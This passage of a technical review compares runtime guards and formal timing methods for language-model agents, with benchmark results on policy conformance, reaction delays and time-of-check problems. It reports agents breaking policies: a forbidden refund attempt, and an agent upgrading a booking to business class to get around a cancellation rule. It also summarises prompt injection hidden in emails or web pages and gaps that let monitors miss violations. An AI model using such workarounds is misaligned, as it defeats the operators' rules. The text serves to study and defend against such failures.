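In one example, the plan for cancelling an airline reservation looked up the booking and calculated its age but did not check whether any of the flights had already departed. Dafny found the omission before the agent had called any tools. When a check fails, the language model gets the error message and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes every check, SOTERIA uses the one that passed the most.

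The language model that carries out the plan receives it as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in, but the model doesn't have to follow the plan. A monitor therefore also checks every call against the rules and blocks any that would break one. For high-stakes work, SOTERIA has a strict mode that permits only the calls in a fully verified plan.

The plans can't contain loops, so in the database move, a plan could not include "check the copy every 5 minutes until it finishes." It would have to list a fixed number of checks, or leave the agent to check on its own initiative.

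### How well the agents did

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They used 115 online-shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. In one, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted this refund even though its instructions included the rule against it.

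Conformance is the percentage of runs in which the agent broke no rule. With Agent-C, it rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These averages appear to combine the ordinary and adversarial tasks, which gave very different results without a guard:

| Model | Tasks | Conformance without a guard | Completed within the rules, no guard | Completed within the rules, Agent-C |
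|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | shop, ordinary | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline, ordinary | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | shop, adversarial | 23.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline, adversarial | 47.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | shop, ordinary | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline, ordinary | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5 | shop, adversarial | 70.6% | – | – |
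| GPT-5 | airline, adversarial | 78.4% | – | – |

On ordinary requests, the guard made these two models much more compliant but only slightly more useful. The open-weight models gained more. With the guard, Qwen3-32B completed 53% of the shop's ordinary tasks within the rules, up from 26% without it, but its average time per ordinary task rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

To test SOTERIA, He and colleagues used 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 involving files, documents and terminal commands. They ran each task with four newer language models and compared SOTERIA with an unguarded agent and three other guards. SOTERIA had 100% conformance in every combination of model and task set, while no alternative exceeded 93%. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, broke a rule in 18% of its unguarded airline runs.

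He and colleagues also report that SOTERIA's task success was on average 1.7 times that of the best alternative. With SOTERIA, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 88% of the airline tasks and 90% of the shop tasks, compared with 56% and 47% for the best other method. These results depend on the definition of success, which requires the agent to complete a task without breaking a rule. Without a guard, Opus 4.6 completed 30% of the file and terminal tasks, but only 12% within the rules. With SOTERIA, it completed fewer tasks overall, 19%, but all of them within the rules.

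SOTERIA's advantage over other guards also depends on how many retries the planner gets. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and three retries instead of eight, SOTERIA succeeded on 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, on 48.0%. That difference could be due to chance. With eight retries, SOTERIA cost about 12 cents per airline task for this model, compared with 3 cents for the unguarded agent.

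A further test separated the effect of the plan from that of the monitor. This table gives conformance on the airline tasks as the researchers added one component after another:

| Components | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 54% |
| Verified plan | 80% | 56% |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 80% | 58% |
| The same, with the monitor | 100% | 100% |

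Verifying the plan prevented few violations, because the proof covered only the plan and the agent was free to depart from it. The monitor closed this gap between the plan and the agent's actions. The success rate also rose, from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini.

Some tasks have no permitted solution, and a guard should stop the agent from completing them. Xiao and colleagues measured both sides on SOPBench, a benchmark of procedures from seven kinds of organisation, including a bank, a library and a university. With 40 tasks from each, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash did as follows:

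| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones. Putting the rules in the prompt worked less well as the number of rules grew, and with ten or more, the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. With ContrAgent, it completed at least 77% however many rules there were.

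Anand and colleagues used a stricter measure for MENTOR, running each task five times and counting it only if all five runs succeeded. GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 21% to 40% on the shop tasks and from 34% to 61% on the airline tasks. The largest gain was on healthcare tasks, where the score of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 85%. These scores are well below 100%, partly because an unfinished task counts as a failure.

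### What 100% conformance means

To evaluate SOTERIA, He and colleagues counted violations of the same 98 formulas that its monitor enforces. A perfect score confirms that the monitor works, but not that the formulas match the policy. Anand and colleagues scored MENTOR with the benchmarks' own evaluators, so a mistake in translating the manual could lower MENTOR's results.

Some of SOTERIA's printed formulas are weaker than the rules they represent. The airline's policy allows compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula for this rule accepts either amount without checking which happened, and another formula requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent that paid $100 per passenger for a delay would satisfy both formulas and count as fully conformant.

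A formula can also match the wording of a policy and miss its purpose. The airline allows customers to cancel business-class bookings, and in one unguarded run the agent upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it. He and colleagues describe this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but the benchmark gave the run full credit because the reservation ended up cancelled. SOTERIA would have blocked the run because the agent never checked whether any flights had departed. If the agent had made this check and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, its cancellation would have satisfied the printed formulas.

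The choice of rules can greatly change a score. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to examine recorded customer-service runs by Claude 3.7. The model got the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the type of business. When they also required every attempt to follow the procedures, the figure fell to 0%. Nearly all the successful runs had broken the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A company might consider this fault minor or serious, but a conformance score gives it the same weight as a refund to the wrong person.

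### Where the rules come from

Kamath and colleagues wrote Agent-C's rules themselves and also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a set from the shop's policy. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, both sets gave 100% conformance and 42% of tasks completed, though Claude's set tended to include redundant checks. This is encouraging, but the test covered one policy and one small agent, and equal scores don't show that the two sets would allow the same calls in every situation.

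In ContrAgent, a language model turns each sentence of a policy into a formula with gaps, and a program fills the gaps with tests from a fixed list. The system then translates the formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. It also checks for contracts that contradict each other, which a person reading them one by one could easily miss. But some rules never become contracts. For the customer-service runs, Xiao and colleagues used only the 37 rules that they could check from the names, arguments and order of tool calls, and left out those that depended on facts in the company's database.

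MENTOR divides the job among three language-model agents. The first translates the manual into formulas, and the second invents example runs and labels each as allowed or forbidden. An ordinary program finds the runs where the formulas and labels conflict, and the two agents revise their work. The third agent resolves any remaining conflicts. Anand and colleagues state that agreement between the formulas and labels doesn't prove that the formulas capture every requirement. For example, the test will miss an error if both agents misread a sentence in the same way. Weaker language models produced worse rules, which reduced compliance.

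MENTOR also needs a language model during the run to turn requests and free-text results into facts that the rules can use. If the model interprets one incorrectly, MENTOR correctly applies its rules to a false fact, as a shield does when its translation function makes a mistake.

For SOTERIA, a language model drafted the formulas and people checked them against each clause of the policy, which took a few hours per benchmark. He et al. also corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones "while auditing the results." The first review had therefore missed these errors, and the final formulas were partly fitted to the test runs. A company could audit its logs the same way, but it would find an error only after an agent had acted on it.

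All these rules concern tool calls, so they can't prevent harm that an agent does in other ways. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on recorded attacks in which someone had hidden instructions in an email or web page that the agent would read. The contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent had made no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others changed what it told the user.

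### Order is not elapsed time

In all four systems, the rules that the papers call "temporal" mainly concern the order of events. In Agent-C, "time *t*" is a position in the trace. SOTERIA numbers the calls and compares the numbers. In ContrAgent, "next" means the agent's next action, whether it comes a second or a day later. MENTOR's formulas describe a sequence of calls and results.

The airline's 24-hour rule shows the difference. A customer may cancel for any reason within 24 hours of booking. SOTERIA's formula for this case requires an earlier call to a tool that calculates the hours since booking, with a result of at most 24. If the agent makes this call 23 hours and 50 minutes after the booking and the customer then takes half an hour to confirm, the formula still allows the cancellation at 24 hours and 20 minutes. The earlier result is still in the trace, and the formula doesn't measure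 the time that has passed since the check. The next section covers the wider problem that facts can change after a guard has checked them.

In the database move, any of the four systems could enforce the rule that the switch-over may not start before the copy ends. The developer would require an earlier status check with the result "copy finished." The rule that the switch-over must start within 5 minutes after the copy ends is harder to enforce. A developer could follow SOTERIA's approach and require an earlier call that returned "5 minutes or less since the copy ended." But the agent could make that call 4 minutes after the copy ends and start the switch-over at 7 minutes, breaking the 5-minute rule.

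Agent-C is a better option because it reads stored facts just before each call. If the copying tool supplied the minutes since the copy ended, Agent-C could block any attempt to start the switch-over after more than 5 minutes. But it can only block calls, so it can't make the switch-over happen on time.

Rules that require an action have the same weakness. A ContrAgent contract can require the switch-over to be the agent's next action after the copy ends. ContrAgent then instructs the agent to start the switch-over and blocks every other action. An agent that waits 20 minutes before starting it still satisfies the contract, because it took no other action in between. All four guards respond when the agent proposes a call or tries to finish, and none of them starts a call because a deadline is near.

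### Rules with a clock

Metric temporal logic can express the missing limits. It works on traces in which every event has a time stamp, and it adds a time interval to operators such as "eventually." The 5-minute rule becomes

G (copy ends → F₍₀,₅₎ switch-over starts),

where G means "always," F means "eventually," and the numbers under F give the earliest and latest permitted time in minutes, with both ends included. Whenever the copy ends, the switch-over must start between 0 and 5 minutes later. Without the interval, this would be an ordinary formula of linear temporal logic, and a switch-over a week later would satisfy it.

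Intervals can also extend into the past. The airline's rule would require the booking to have been made at most 24 hours before any cancellation without a special reason. A guard can check this by comparing the time stamps of the two events instead of relying on an earlier calculation, so a customer who takes half an hour to confirm can't cancel after the limit has passed.

Kamath and colleagues mention earlier research on enforcing rules in a version of this logic that also covers data, such as order numbers. MonPoly, a monitoring program from ETH Zurich, checks time-stamped logs against rules of this kind. It requires every interval that extends into the future to have an upper limit, because otherwise it might have to wait forever to determine whether a rule was followed.

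### What a monitor can decide

How soon a monitor can reach a verdict depends on the rule:

| Rule | When can the monitor report success? | When can it report a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| The switch-over finishes by minute 40 | when it finishes in time | once minute 40 has passed |
| Every copy is followed by a switch-over within 5 minutes | only when the job is over, since another copy could begin | once 5 minutes have passed without one |
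| Every cancellation comes within 24 hours of booking | only when no more cancellations are possible | at the moment of a late cancellation |
| The switch-over eventually finishes | when it finishes | never, while the job is still running |
| Backups keep happening forever | never | never |

For rules without a deadline, ContrAgent waits until the session ends and then reports any unfulfilled duties. This works for a customer-service conversation, which eventually ends, but not for an agent that runs continuously.

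To catch a missed deadline promptly, a monitor has to track time. A log of tool calls gets no new entries while an agent is idle or stuck. If the agent stops responding at minute 31 and the next entry appears at minute 60, a monitor that reads only the log will detect a missed 40-minute deadline 20 minutes late. A timer that adds an entry every few seconds solves this problem.

The time stamps also need to be right. Suppose the copy ends at minute 20, but the agent does not notice until minute 24, and the log records minute 24 as the end of the copy. A switch-over at minute 28 will then appear to happen 4 minutes after the copy, when it really happens 8 minutes after. The monitor will report no violation of the 5-minute rule, although the data are too old to use.

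Even with perfect time stamps, a monitor can report a late switch-over only after the deadline has passed. An operator can get an earlier warning by monitoring a stricter limit, such as 3 minutes after the copy ends. If the copy ends at minute 20, the alarm comes at minute 23, which leaves 2 minutes for a person or program to start the switch-over. If the copy takes the full 30 minutes, the alarm comes at minute 33 and leaves only 1 minute, because the last safe start is minute 34.

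## What happens to the guarantee when the agent reacts late?

A warning that leaves 1 minute to spare helps only if someone can act within that minute. The strategies in earlier sections also depend on the agent acting in time. The standard timed game assumes that the agent observes each event the moment it happens and that its actions take effect at once. A real agent needs time to notice an event, decide what to do and get its command carried out. This total time is called the reaction delay.

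Larsen and Zimmermann list many causes of such delays. A control program may read its sensors only at intervals, and recognising an object in a camera image takes computing time. A command to a drone has to cross a network, and a heavy motor takes time to speed up. Some delays are deliberate, such as those caused by the safety checks a chemical plant runs before changing a process.

### The 4-minute margin

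In the database move, the longest copy ends at minute 30, and the switch-over must start by minute 34. The strategy "start the switch-over as soon as the copy ends" is therefore still safe if the agent takes up to 4 minutes to react.

Every part of the delay uses up some of those 4 minutes. Suppose the agent checks on the copy every 2 minutes and takes up to 90 seconds to decide, and the server takes up to 20 seconds to carry out the command. In the worst case, the copy ends just after a check and the switch-over starts 3 minutes and 50 seconds later. If the agent checked every 3 minutes, the worst case would be 4 minutes and 50 seconds, and the proof would no longer hold.

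Random tests could easily miss an agent that is slightly too slow, just as they could miss the planner that always waits 5 minutes. With the same evenly spread durations, an agent that always takes 4.5 minutes to react misses the deadline in only about 1 run in 640.

Delays add up when the agent has to react more than once. In the version of the database move where the copy may be corrupt, an agent that reacts instantly can restore a backup if the copy fails by minute 19. An agent that waits to see each step end and takes 2 minutes to react loses 2 minutes before the restore and another 2 before the switch-over, so it can safely restore the backup only if the copy fails by minute 15. If it followed the original strategy after a failure at minute 17, the switch-over could start as late as minute 36.

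### Ordering an action in advance

In Larsen and Zimmermann's timed games under delayed control, the agent schedules each action to happen after a fixed delay, which it picks from a finite list. Before the action happens, the environment can move and other scheduled actions can take effect. A state of the game therefore includes the pending actions and the time left until each one, as well as the location and the clock readings.

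The example is a toy production line. A box on a conveyor belt passes through four stages: the start of the belt, a drill, a paint station and a piston. It spends 8 to 10 seconds at each. The controller must get the box kicked off the belt while it is at the piston. A kick at any earlier stage is an error, and without a kick the box falls off the end. The controller can order a kick that takes effect after either 13 or 22 seconds.

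The controller has to order the kick before the box reaches the piston, because the box leaves the piston within 10 seconds and even the faster kick takes 13. One option is to order the 22-second kick when the box reaches the drill. The box will get to the piston 16 to 20 seconds after that and leave it 24 to 30 seconds after that, so it is certain to be there between seconds 20 and 24, and the kick lands in the middle of that window. Alternatively, the controller can wait until the box reaches the paint station and order the 13-second kick. The box is then certain to be at the piston between 10 and 16 seconds later, so this kick also lands in the middle of the window.

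These windows also show how much timing error each strategy can tolerate. The controller can order the first kick almost 2 seconds late and the second almost 3 seconds late. A kick aimed at the end of a window would be just as correct in the model, but any extra delay would make it miss.

If the box spends 6 to 10 seconds at each stage, no strategy works. A box that has just reached the drill might take 20 seconds to reach the piston, or might have left it after 18, so no kick timed from the drill is sure to hit it. A kick that lands 10 to 12 seconds after the box reaches the paint station would be sure to hit it, but the 13-second kick lands too late. An 11-second kick would work, so the extra uncertainty is a problem only because the available commands are too slow.

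### Steady and unpredictable delays

Scheduling ahead can also help with the database move. Suppose the command to start the switch-over always takes exactly 5 minutes to take effect. An agent that waits for the copy to end could then start the switch-over at minute 35, which is too late. But the agent can follow a different rule:

- If the copy ends by minute 26, send the command at once. The switch-over starts 5 minutes after the copy ends, at minute 31 or earlier.
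- If the copy is still running at minute 26, send the command anyway. The switch-over starts at minute 31, when even the longest copy has ended, and less than 5 minutes after the copy's end.

The same timing works if commands take effect immediately but news of the copy arrives 5 minutes late. At minute 31, the latest report shows the copy still running at minute 26, but the agent can work out that the copy must have ended by minute 30. Larsen and Zimmermann note that late actions and late observations are equivalent in this sense, as earlier work on games without clocks argued.

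The rule works only because the delay is always the same. If the delay can be anything from 0 to 4.5 minutes, the agent has no safe strategy. A command sent while the copy is still running might take effect before the copy ends, and one sent when the copy ends at minute 30 might not take effect until minute 34.5. A fixed 5-minute delay is therefore easier to handle than an unpredictable delay that is always shorter.

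The agents in Larsen and Zimmermann's games know the delay of each action when they schedule it. If a delay is unpredictable, an engineer can model it as an ordinary uncontrollable one. Sending the command moves the game to a new location, "command sent," and the environment decides when the command takes effect, within set bounds. The result is a standard timed game, which existing tools can solve.

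### When an algorithm can find the strategy

Larsen and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can always determine whether a winning strategy exists in a game with delayed actions if the number of pending actions is unlimited. This is true even for games with one clock, one possible delay and an environment that never acts.

The proof uses the list of pending actions as a computer's memory. The counts of two kinds of pending action serve as two counters, which are enough to carry out any computation. So an algorithm that could solve all these games could also determine whether any given program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can do.

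The problem becomes solvable if the number of pending actions is limited. The method turns the game into an ordinary timed game by giving each pending action its own clock and recording the pending actions in the location. The number of locations can grow exponentially with the limit, and solving the resulting game takes exponential time, so the method takes doubly exponential time overall. The problem is at least as hard as solving an ordinary timed game, but there may be a faster method.

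The rules of the game often imply a limit. Suppose every loop in the game takes at least *T* seconds and schedules at most *S* actions, and the longest delay is *D*. Then at most

(⌈*D*/*T*⌉ + 1) · *S*

actions can be pending at once, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. On the conveyor belt, the controller must leave at least 8 seconds between orders, so the limit is (⌈22/8⌉ + 1) · 1 = 4. In the database move, the agent sends only one command, so the game needs just one extra clock.

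### Shields with late information

A shield can react late too. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) presents shields that guarantee safety even when their information is out of date. The method adds the worst-case delay to the safety game. Because the exact current state is then uncertain, the shield has to choose actions that are safe in every state the world might have reached by now. In the database move, if the signal that the copy has ended reaches the shield 2 minutes late, the shield could let the agent wait only 3 more minutes instead of 5.

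*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes two measures of how much room for error a state leaves. The robustness of a state is its distance from an unsafe state in the game. Its controllability is the longest delay under which the state still counts as safe. By analogy, the controllability of the database move just after the copy ends is 5 minutes if the copy ended by minute 29 and 4 minutes if it ended at minute 30. When several corrections are safe, a delay-resilient shield tries to choose one that will require fewer interventions later.

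The researchers tested these shields in a driving simulator, where a car had to avoid pedestrians and other cars at intersections. The shields work in discrete steps, and the 2023 paper leaves continuous time to future research. Larsen and Zimmermann have since developed theory for timed games with delays but did not build a shield.

All these methods require a known maximum delay. For a language-model agent, much of the delay is time spent generating text, which can vary greatly between requests.

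### Language models against a running clock

Most tests of language-model agents pause the task until the model responds. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) let the task continue. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food that soon disappears, and cooking with a partner. If the agent hasn't chosen a move in time, the game makes a default move, such as continuing in the same direction.

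Time was measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates, so that the results would not depend on hardware. The game advanced once every 32,000 tokens at the slowest setting and once every 4,000 at the fastest. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 at the slowest setting but only 0.05 at the fastest. The experiment had no fully paused version, but the score of 0.92 shows that the agent could play well when it had enough time.

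An agent that answered quickly responded in time but played badly on harder games. At a fixed speed, its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. Cutting off a reasoning model when its time ran out didn't solve the problem, because it often hadn't chosen a move by then.

Wen and colleagues got better results by running two models in parallel. One plans at length, while the other chooses each move from the latest state of the game and the planner's unfinished reasoning. This combination scored 0.90 at the slowest setting and 0.58 at the fastest.

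Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, compared paused and running games directly. Their RealtimeBench has 180 tasks in six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The agent reads a text description of the game and picks an action, and its previous action continues until the new one arrives. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model designed to choose quickly from a list, which took about half a second. These are their average scores out of 100 on the test tasks:

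| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused while the model responds | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Running | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Running 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Running twice as fast | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol was better at five of the six games when they were paused, but much worse overall when they kept running. In one run of Snake, turning left was safe when the agent observed the board. The response took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moves every 667 milliseconds, so it had already moved down a row, where turning left was fatal.

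Speed alone was also not enough for a high score. The fastest of the 13 models tested responded in a quarter of a second and scored 7.4, while the highest-scoring model took 0.8 seconds and scored 16.6.

Average response times also hide rare long delays. One model typically took 0.9 seconds to respond in Mario, but 5% of its responses took more than 13.6 seconds. GPT-6.1-sol was slowest in Tetris, where 5% of its responses took more than 86 seconds. A delay of 86 seconds would fit within the 4-minute margin of the database move, but the proof also has to cover the slowest responses, and the benchmark sets no upper limit on those.

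### Teaching a model to be on time

Pan and colleagues also used the slow model to train the fast one. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average score on running games rose from 13.5 to 24.2. As in synthesis, the slow reasoning happened beforehand, but the instructions had only passed tests in a set of trial games. The method also needs games that the slow model can pause and replay, which rules out many real tasks.

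In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to decide how long to think. They made three changes to ordinary training. They kept the games running while the model thought, which improved its score in Snake by an average of 48 points out of 100. They also gave the model new observations in the middle of its reasoning, which improved the Snake score by an average of 10 points, and gradually sped up the clock during training, which improved it by an average of 17.

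The tests also included a version of Frogger that the model hadn't trained on, in which a frog must cross a busy road and return. The table shows the percentage of games that each of three versions of the model won. The clock runs faster when there are fewer tokens per update.

| Tokens per update | Trained without a clock | Trained with a fixed thinking limit | Trained with all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
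| 400 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 94.6 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 91.8 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 27.3 | 88.3 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 69.3 |

The model trained without a clock lost only through inaction, such as when a car hit the frog while the model was still thinking. The model with a fixed limit always moved in time, so all its losses came from bad moves. At the fastest setting, the third version lost 19% of its games through inaction and 12% through bad moves. Training had made both kinds of failure less common. The experiment covered only one small model and two simple games.

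Telling a model its time limit doesn't ensure that it finishes on time. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a timer and three-quarters of the time they normally needed to solve a problem. GPT-5.1 finished 34% of the problems in one mathematics test on time, and used the timer on only 8%. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to manage its time always used the timer, but finished only 56% on time.

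A faster model also isn't always better. In text-based games, Ma and colleagues found that when tools responded immediately, a smaller model could sometimes beat a larger one by taking more turns. But when each tool call took about 50 seconds, the largest model did best in all four games. The database copy takes at least 10 minutes, so an operator might reasonably prefer a slower, more capable model, as long as it can always react within the 4-minute margin.

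### Acting on an old check

An agent can meet every deadline and still act too late, because a fact it checked may have changed by the time it acts. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU. For example, an agent may find a free slot in a calendar and book it a few seconds later, after someone else has taken it.

Some check results go out of date more easily than others. "The database copy has ended" stays true unless someone restarts the copy. "The copy ended less than 5 minutes ago" becomes false at a predictable time, so the agent can allow for the delay. If a check shows that 3 minutes have passed and the switch-over will start within the next minute, it will meet the 5-minute limit. A price or a calendar slot can change at any moment, so the agent can't calculate how long a check of either will stay true.

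Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how often agents run this risk. Their TOCTOU-Bench has 66 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. They judged that 56 of the tasks could go wrong if something changed between two tool calls. They then tested three defences with GPT-4o as the agent:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
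- **Monitoring for risky pairs of tool calls.** The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those that the agent planned itself.
- **Combining two tools into one,** so that the agent doesn't stop to think between them. In the Slack messaging tasks, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, this is a drop from about 8 runs to about 5, which could be due to chance. The paper doesn't explain why only 12% of runs counted as vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans did, so these figures are hard to compare.

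Agents that use a web browser face the same problem on pages they don't control. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the lack of an atomic check-and-use step, in which nothing could change between checking the page and acting on it. A web page keeps loading content and updating prices while the language model decides where to click, and browsers have no standard way for an agent to freeze the page. Human users don't need one, and freezing pages would interfere with how modern sites work.

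The paper's remedy is to check the page again just before the agent acts. A monitor records relevant changes to the page's content and layout while the agent plans. If it has recorded none by the time the agent is ready, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the system cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second, but according to the paper, software on the user's side can't remove it completely.

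This remedy, like a shield that can only block actions, can't help an agent meet a deadline. If the page keeps changing, the system may cancel one attempt after another until time runs out.

### Which remedies restore the proof?

Adding the reaction delay to the model restores the proof, as long as the delay stays within its bounds. That is hard to guarantee for a language model, but the operator can make a simpler program responsible for meeting the deadline. In the database move, the early alarm from the previous section could trigger such a program to start the switch-over if the language model hasn't already. This leaves at least 1 minute for the program's delays in detecting the end of the copy and getting its command carried out. An engineer can bound those delays much more easily than the language model's thinking time.

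The other way to restore a proof is to have the system that holds the facts perform the check and the action as one indivisible step. At minute 0, the agent could send the new server a single command to start the switch-over when the copy ends. The agent's thinking time would then no longer matter, though the model used in the proof would still have to include the server's own delay. Similarly, an online shop could let an agent send a maximum price with its order and refuse the order if the current price was higher. This needs the shop's cooperation, which a browser agent usually can't count on. Running two ordinary tools in quick succession doesn't have the same effect, because something can still change between them.

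Faster models, training with a clock, rewritten requests and last-minute checks can all lower the failure rate, but they don't restore a proof of safety. If changes come at random, cutting the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 makes a change during the gap about 24 times less likely. But a proof has to hold for the worst possible timing, and a change can still happen during a 0.07-second gap.

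## What happens when a delay falls outside the model?

The proof for the database move covers copies that take 10 to 30 minutes. If a copy ends at minute 36, no action can guarantee that the move finishes by minute 40. An agent that starts the switch-over immediately will finish between minutes 38 and 42, so it meets the deadline only if the switch-over takes 4 minutes or less.

A copy that ends at minute 33 also breaks the upper bound, but an agent that acts within 1 minute still succeeds, because it still starts by minute 34. The strategy therefore works for some delays that its proof doesn't cover. This extra room comes out of the same 4 spare minutes that the agent needs for reacting. Suppose the copy ends *u* minutes after minute 30, the agent takes *r* minutes to react, and the switch-over takes *v* minutes more than its 6-minute maximum. The move is sure to meet the deadline if

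*u* + *r* + *v* ≤ 4.

An agent that may take 3 minutes and 50 seconds to react, like the one in the previous section, can tolerate a copy that is only 10 seconds too long.

Some strategies fail worse than others when a delay exceeds its bound. An agent that waits to see the copy end will never send users to an incomplete database, however long the copy takes. The earlier strategy for commands that need 5 minutes to take effect sends the command at minute 26, even if the copy is still running. If the copy ends at minute 33, the switch-over will have started at minute 31 with data missing. An operator who doubts a bound therefore has a reason to prefer a strategy that waits for the event.

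A delay shorter than the model's lower bound can also cause a failure. In an earlier example, the agent had to notify users 5 to 10 minutes before the copy ended, and it could do so because the final verification took at least 7 minutes. If verification takes only 4 minutes, even an immediate notice comes too late.

### Where duration bounds come from

Engineers get duration bounds from specifications, measurements and expert judgement. For example, a supplier might promise that a copy finishes within 30 minutes. Software can also enforce this limit by stopping every copy that is still running at minute 30. But a stopped copy is useless, so the model must then include copies that fail at minute 30 and a safe response to them.

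When a system is new or has not been timed, experts estimate its delays using their judgement. Nobody knows how often these estimates are wrong until someone compares them with later runs.

With measurements, it is tempting to use the longest duration so far as the upper bound. But nothing stops the next run from taking longer. Suppose an operator has timed *n* copies, and that these durations and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 values is equally likely. Each of them is then equally likely to be the longest, so the next copy takes longer than all the earlier ones with a probability of at most

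1/(*n* + 1).

After an operator has timed 50 copies, the chance that the next one takes longer than all of them is about 2%. To reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000, the operator would have to time 999 copies. Ignoring ties, the chance that at least one of the next *m* copies takes longer than all of the first *n* is *m*/(*n* + *m*). So an operator who times 50 copies, uses the longest time as the bound and then runs 50 more has an even chance of exceeding the bound at least once. The calculation doesn't depend on how the durations are distributed, but it doesn't limit how much longer the next copy might take.

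Exchangeability fails when conditions change. If the database keeps growing and every copy takes longer than the last, the next copy will take longer than any the operator has timed, no matter how many that is. Exchangeability also fails if the operator measures at night and runs the move at midday, or if an attacker can slow the network.

Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, timed a roadside system that decides whether an approaching emergency vehicle may have a green light. The longest decision took 624.2 milliseconds in 50 trials on a quiet network and 656.2 milliseconds in 7 trials on a flooded one. If flooding had made no difference, the longest of all 57 times would still have been among those 7 about 12% of the time, so the higher maximum alone is weak evidence of an effect. But even the fastest decision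 on the flooded network was slower than 31 of the 50 on the quiet one, which would happen by chance only about once in 400. The two sets of measurements were therefore probably not exchangeable. The paper reports its longest times as the longest observed, not as worst cases.

### Leaving the bounds open

If nobody is sure of a bound, an engineer can ask which bounds would be good enough. A parametric timed game replaces some of the numbers in a timed game with unknowns, called parameters. In the database move, let *p* be the longest possible copy and *q* the longest possible switch-over. An agent that reacts instantly has a winning strategy exactly when

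*p* + *q* ≤ 40.

The formula is more useful than a single "yes" for delays of 30 and 6 minutes. If the operator later measures a 33-minute copy, the formula shows that the plan is still safe as long as the switch-over takes at most 7 minutes.

The method of Dahlsen-Jensen and colleagues finds such conditions automatically. It searches the game as usual but keeps the parameters as symbols in the clock conditions. It returns the parameter values for which the agent can win, along with a strategy that the researchers prove wins for all of them. The strategy's instructions may mention a parameter, as in "act once the clock reaches *p*", and the agent needs to know its value to follow them.

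The proof assumes that each parameter stays the same throughout a run, so a copy may take any time up to *p*, but *p* itself cannot change. The search may also never finish, because most questions about timed automata with parameters are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case.

Dahlsen-Jensen and colleagues tested the method on the production cell described earlier (the robot and press), with one to four plates. They fixed every bound except the shortest time between plates, which they left open. The result is a condition the factory can try to meet, for example by slowing the supply of plates.

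### Adding a margin for noise

When many small delays add up, engineers often describe them with a noise model and leave a safety margin. *WinkTPG* (Yan, Smith and Li, 2026) does this for robots that share a warehouse floor. A planner first chooses each robot's path and decides which robot crosses each shared spot first. The framework then computes each robot's speed, leaving a gap between one robot's planned departure from a spot and the next robot's planned arrival.

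The size of the gap depends on the noise model. The last column gives the share of crossings that happened in the wrong order in simulations with 100 robots.

| Assumed timing error | Required gap | What is guaranteed | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional fixed delays, up to a total per robot | the longest delay the first robot can have built up | the right order in every run | 0% |
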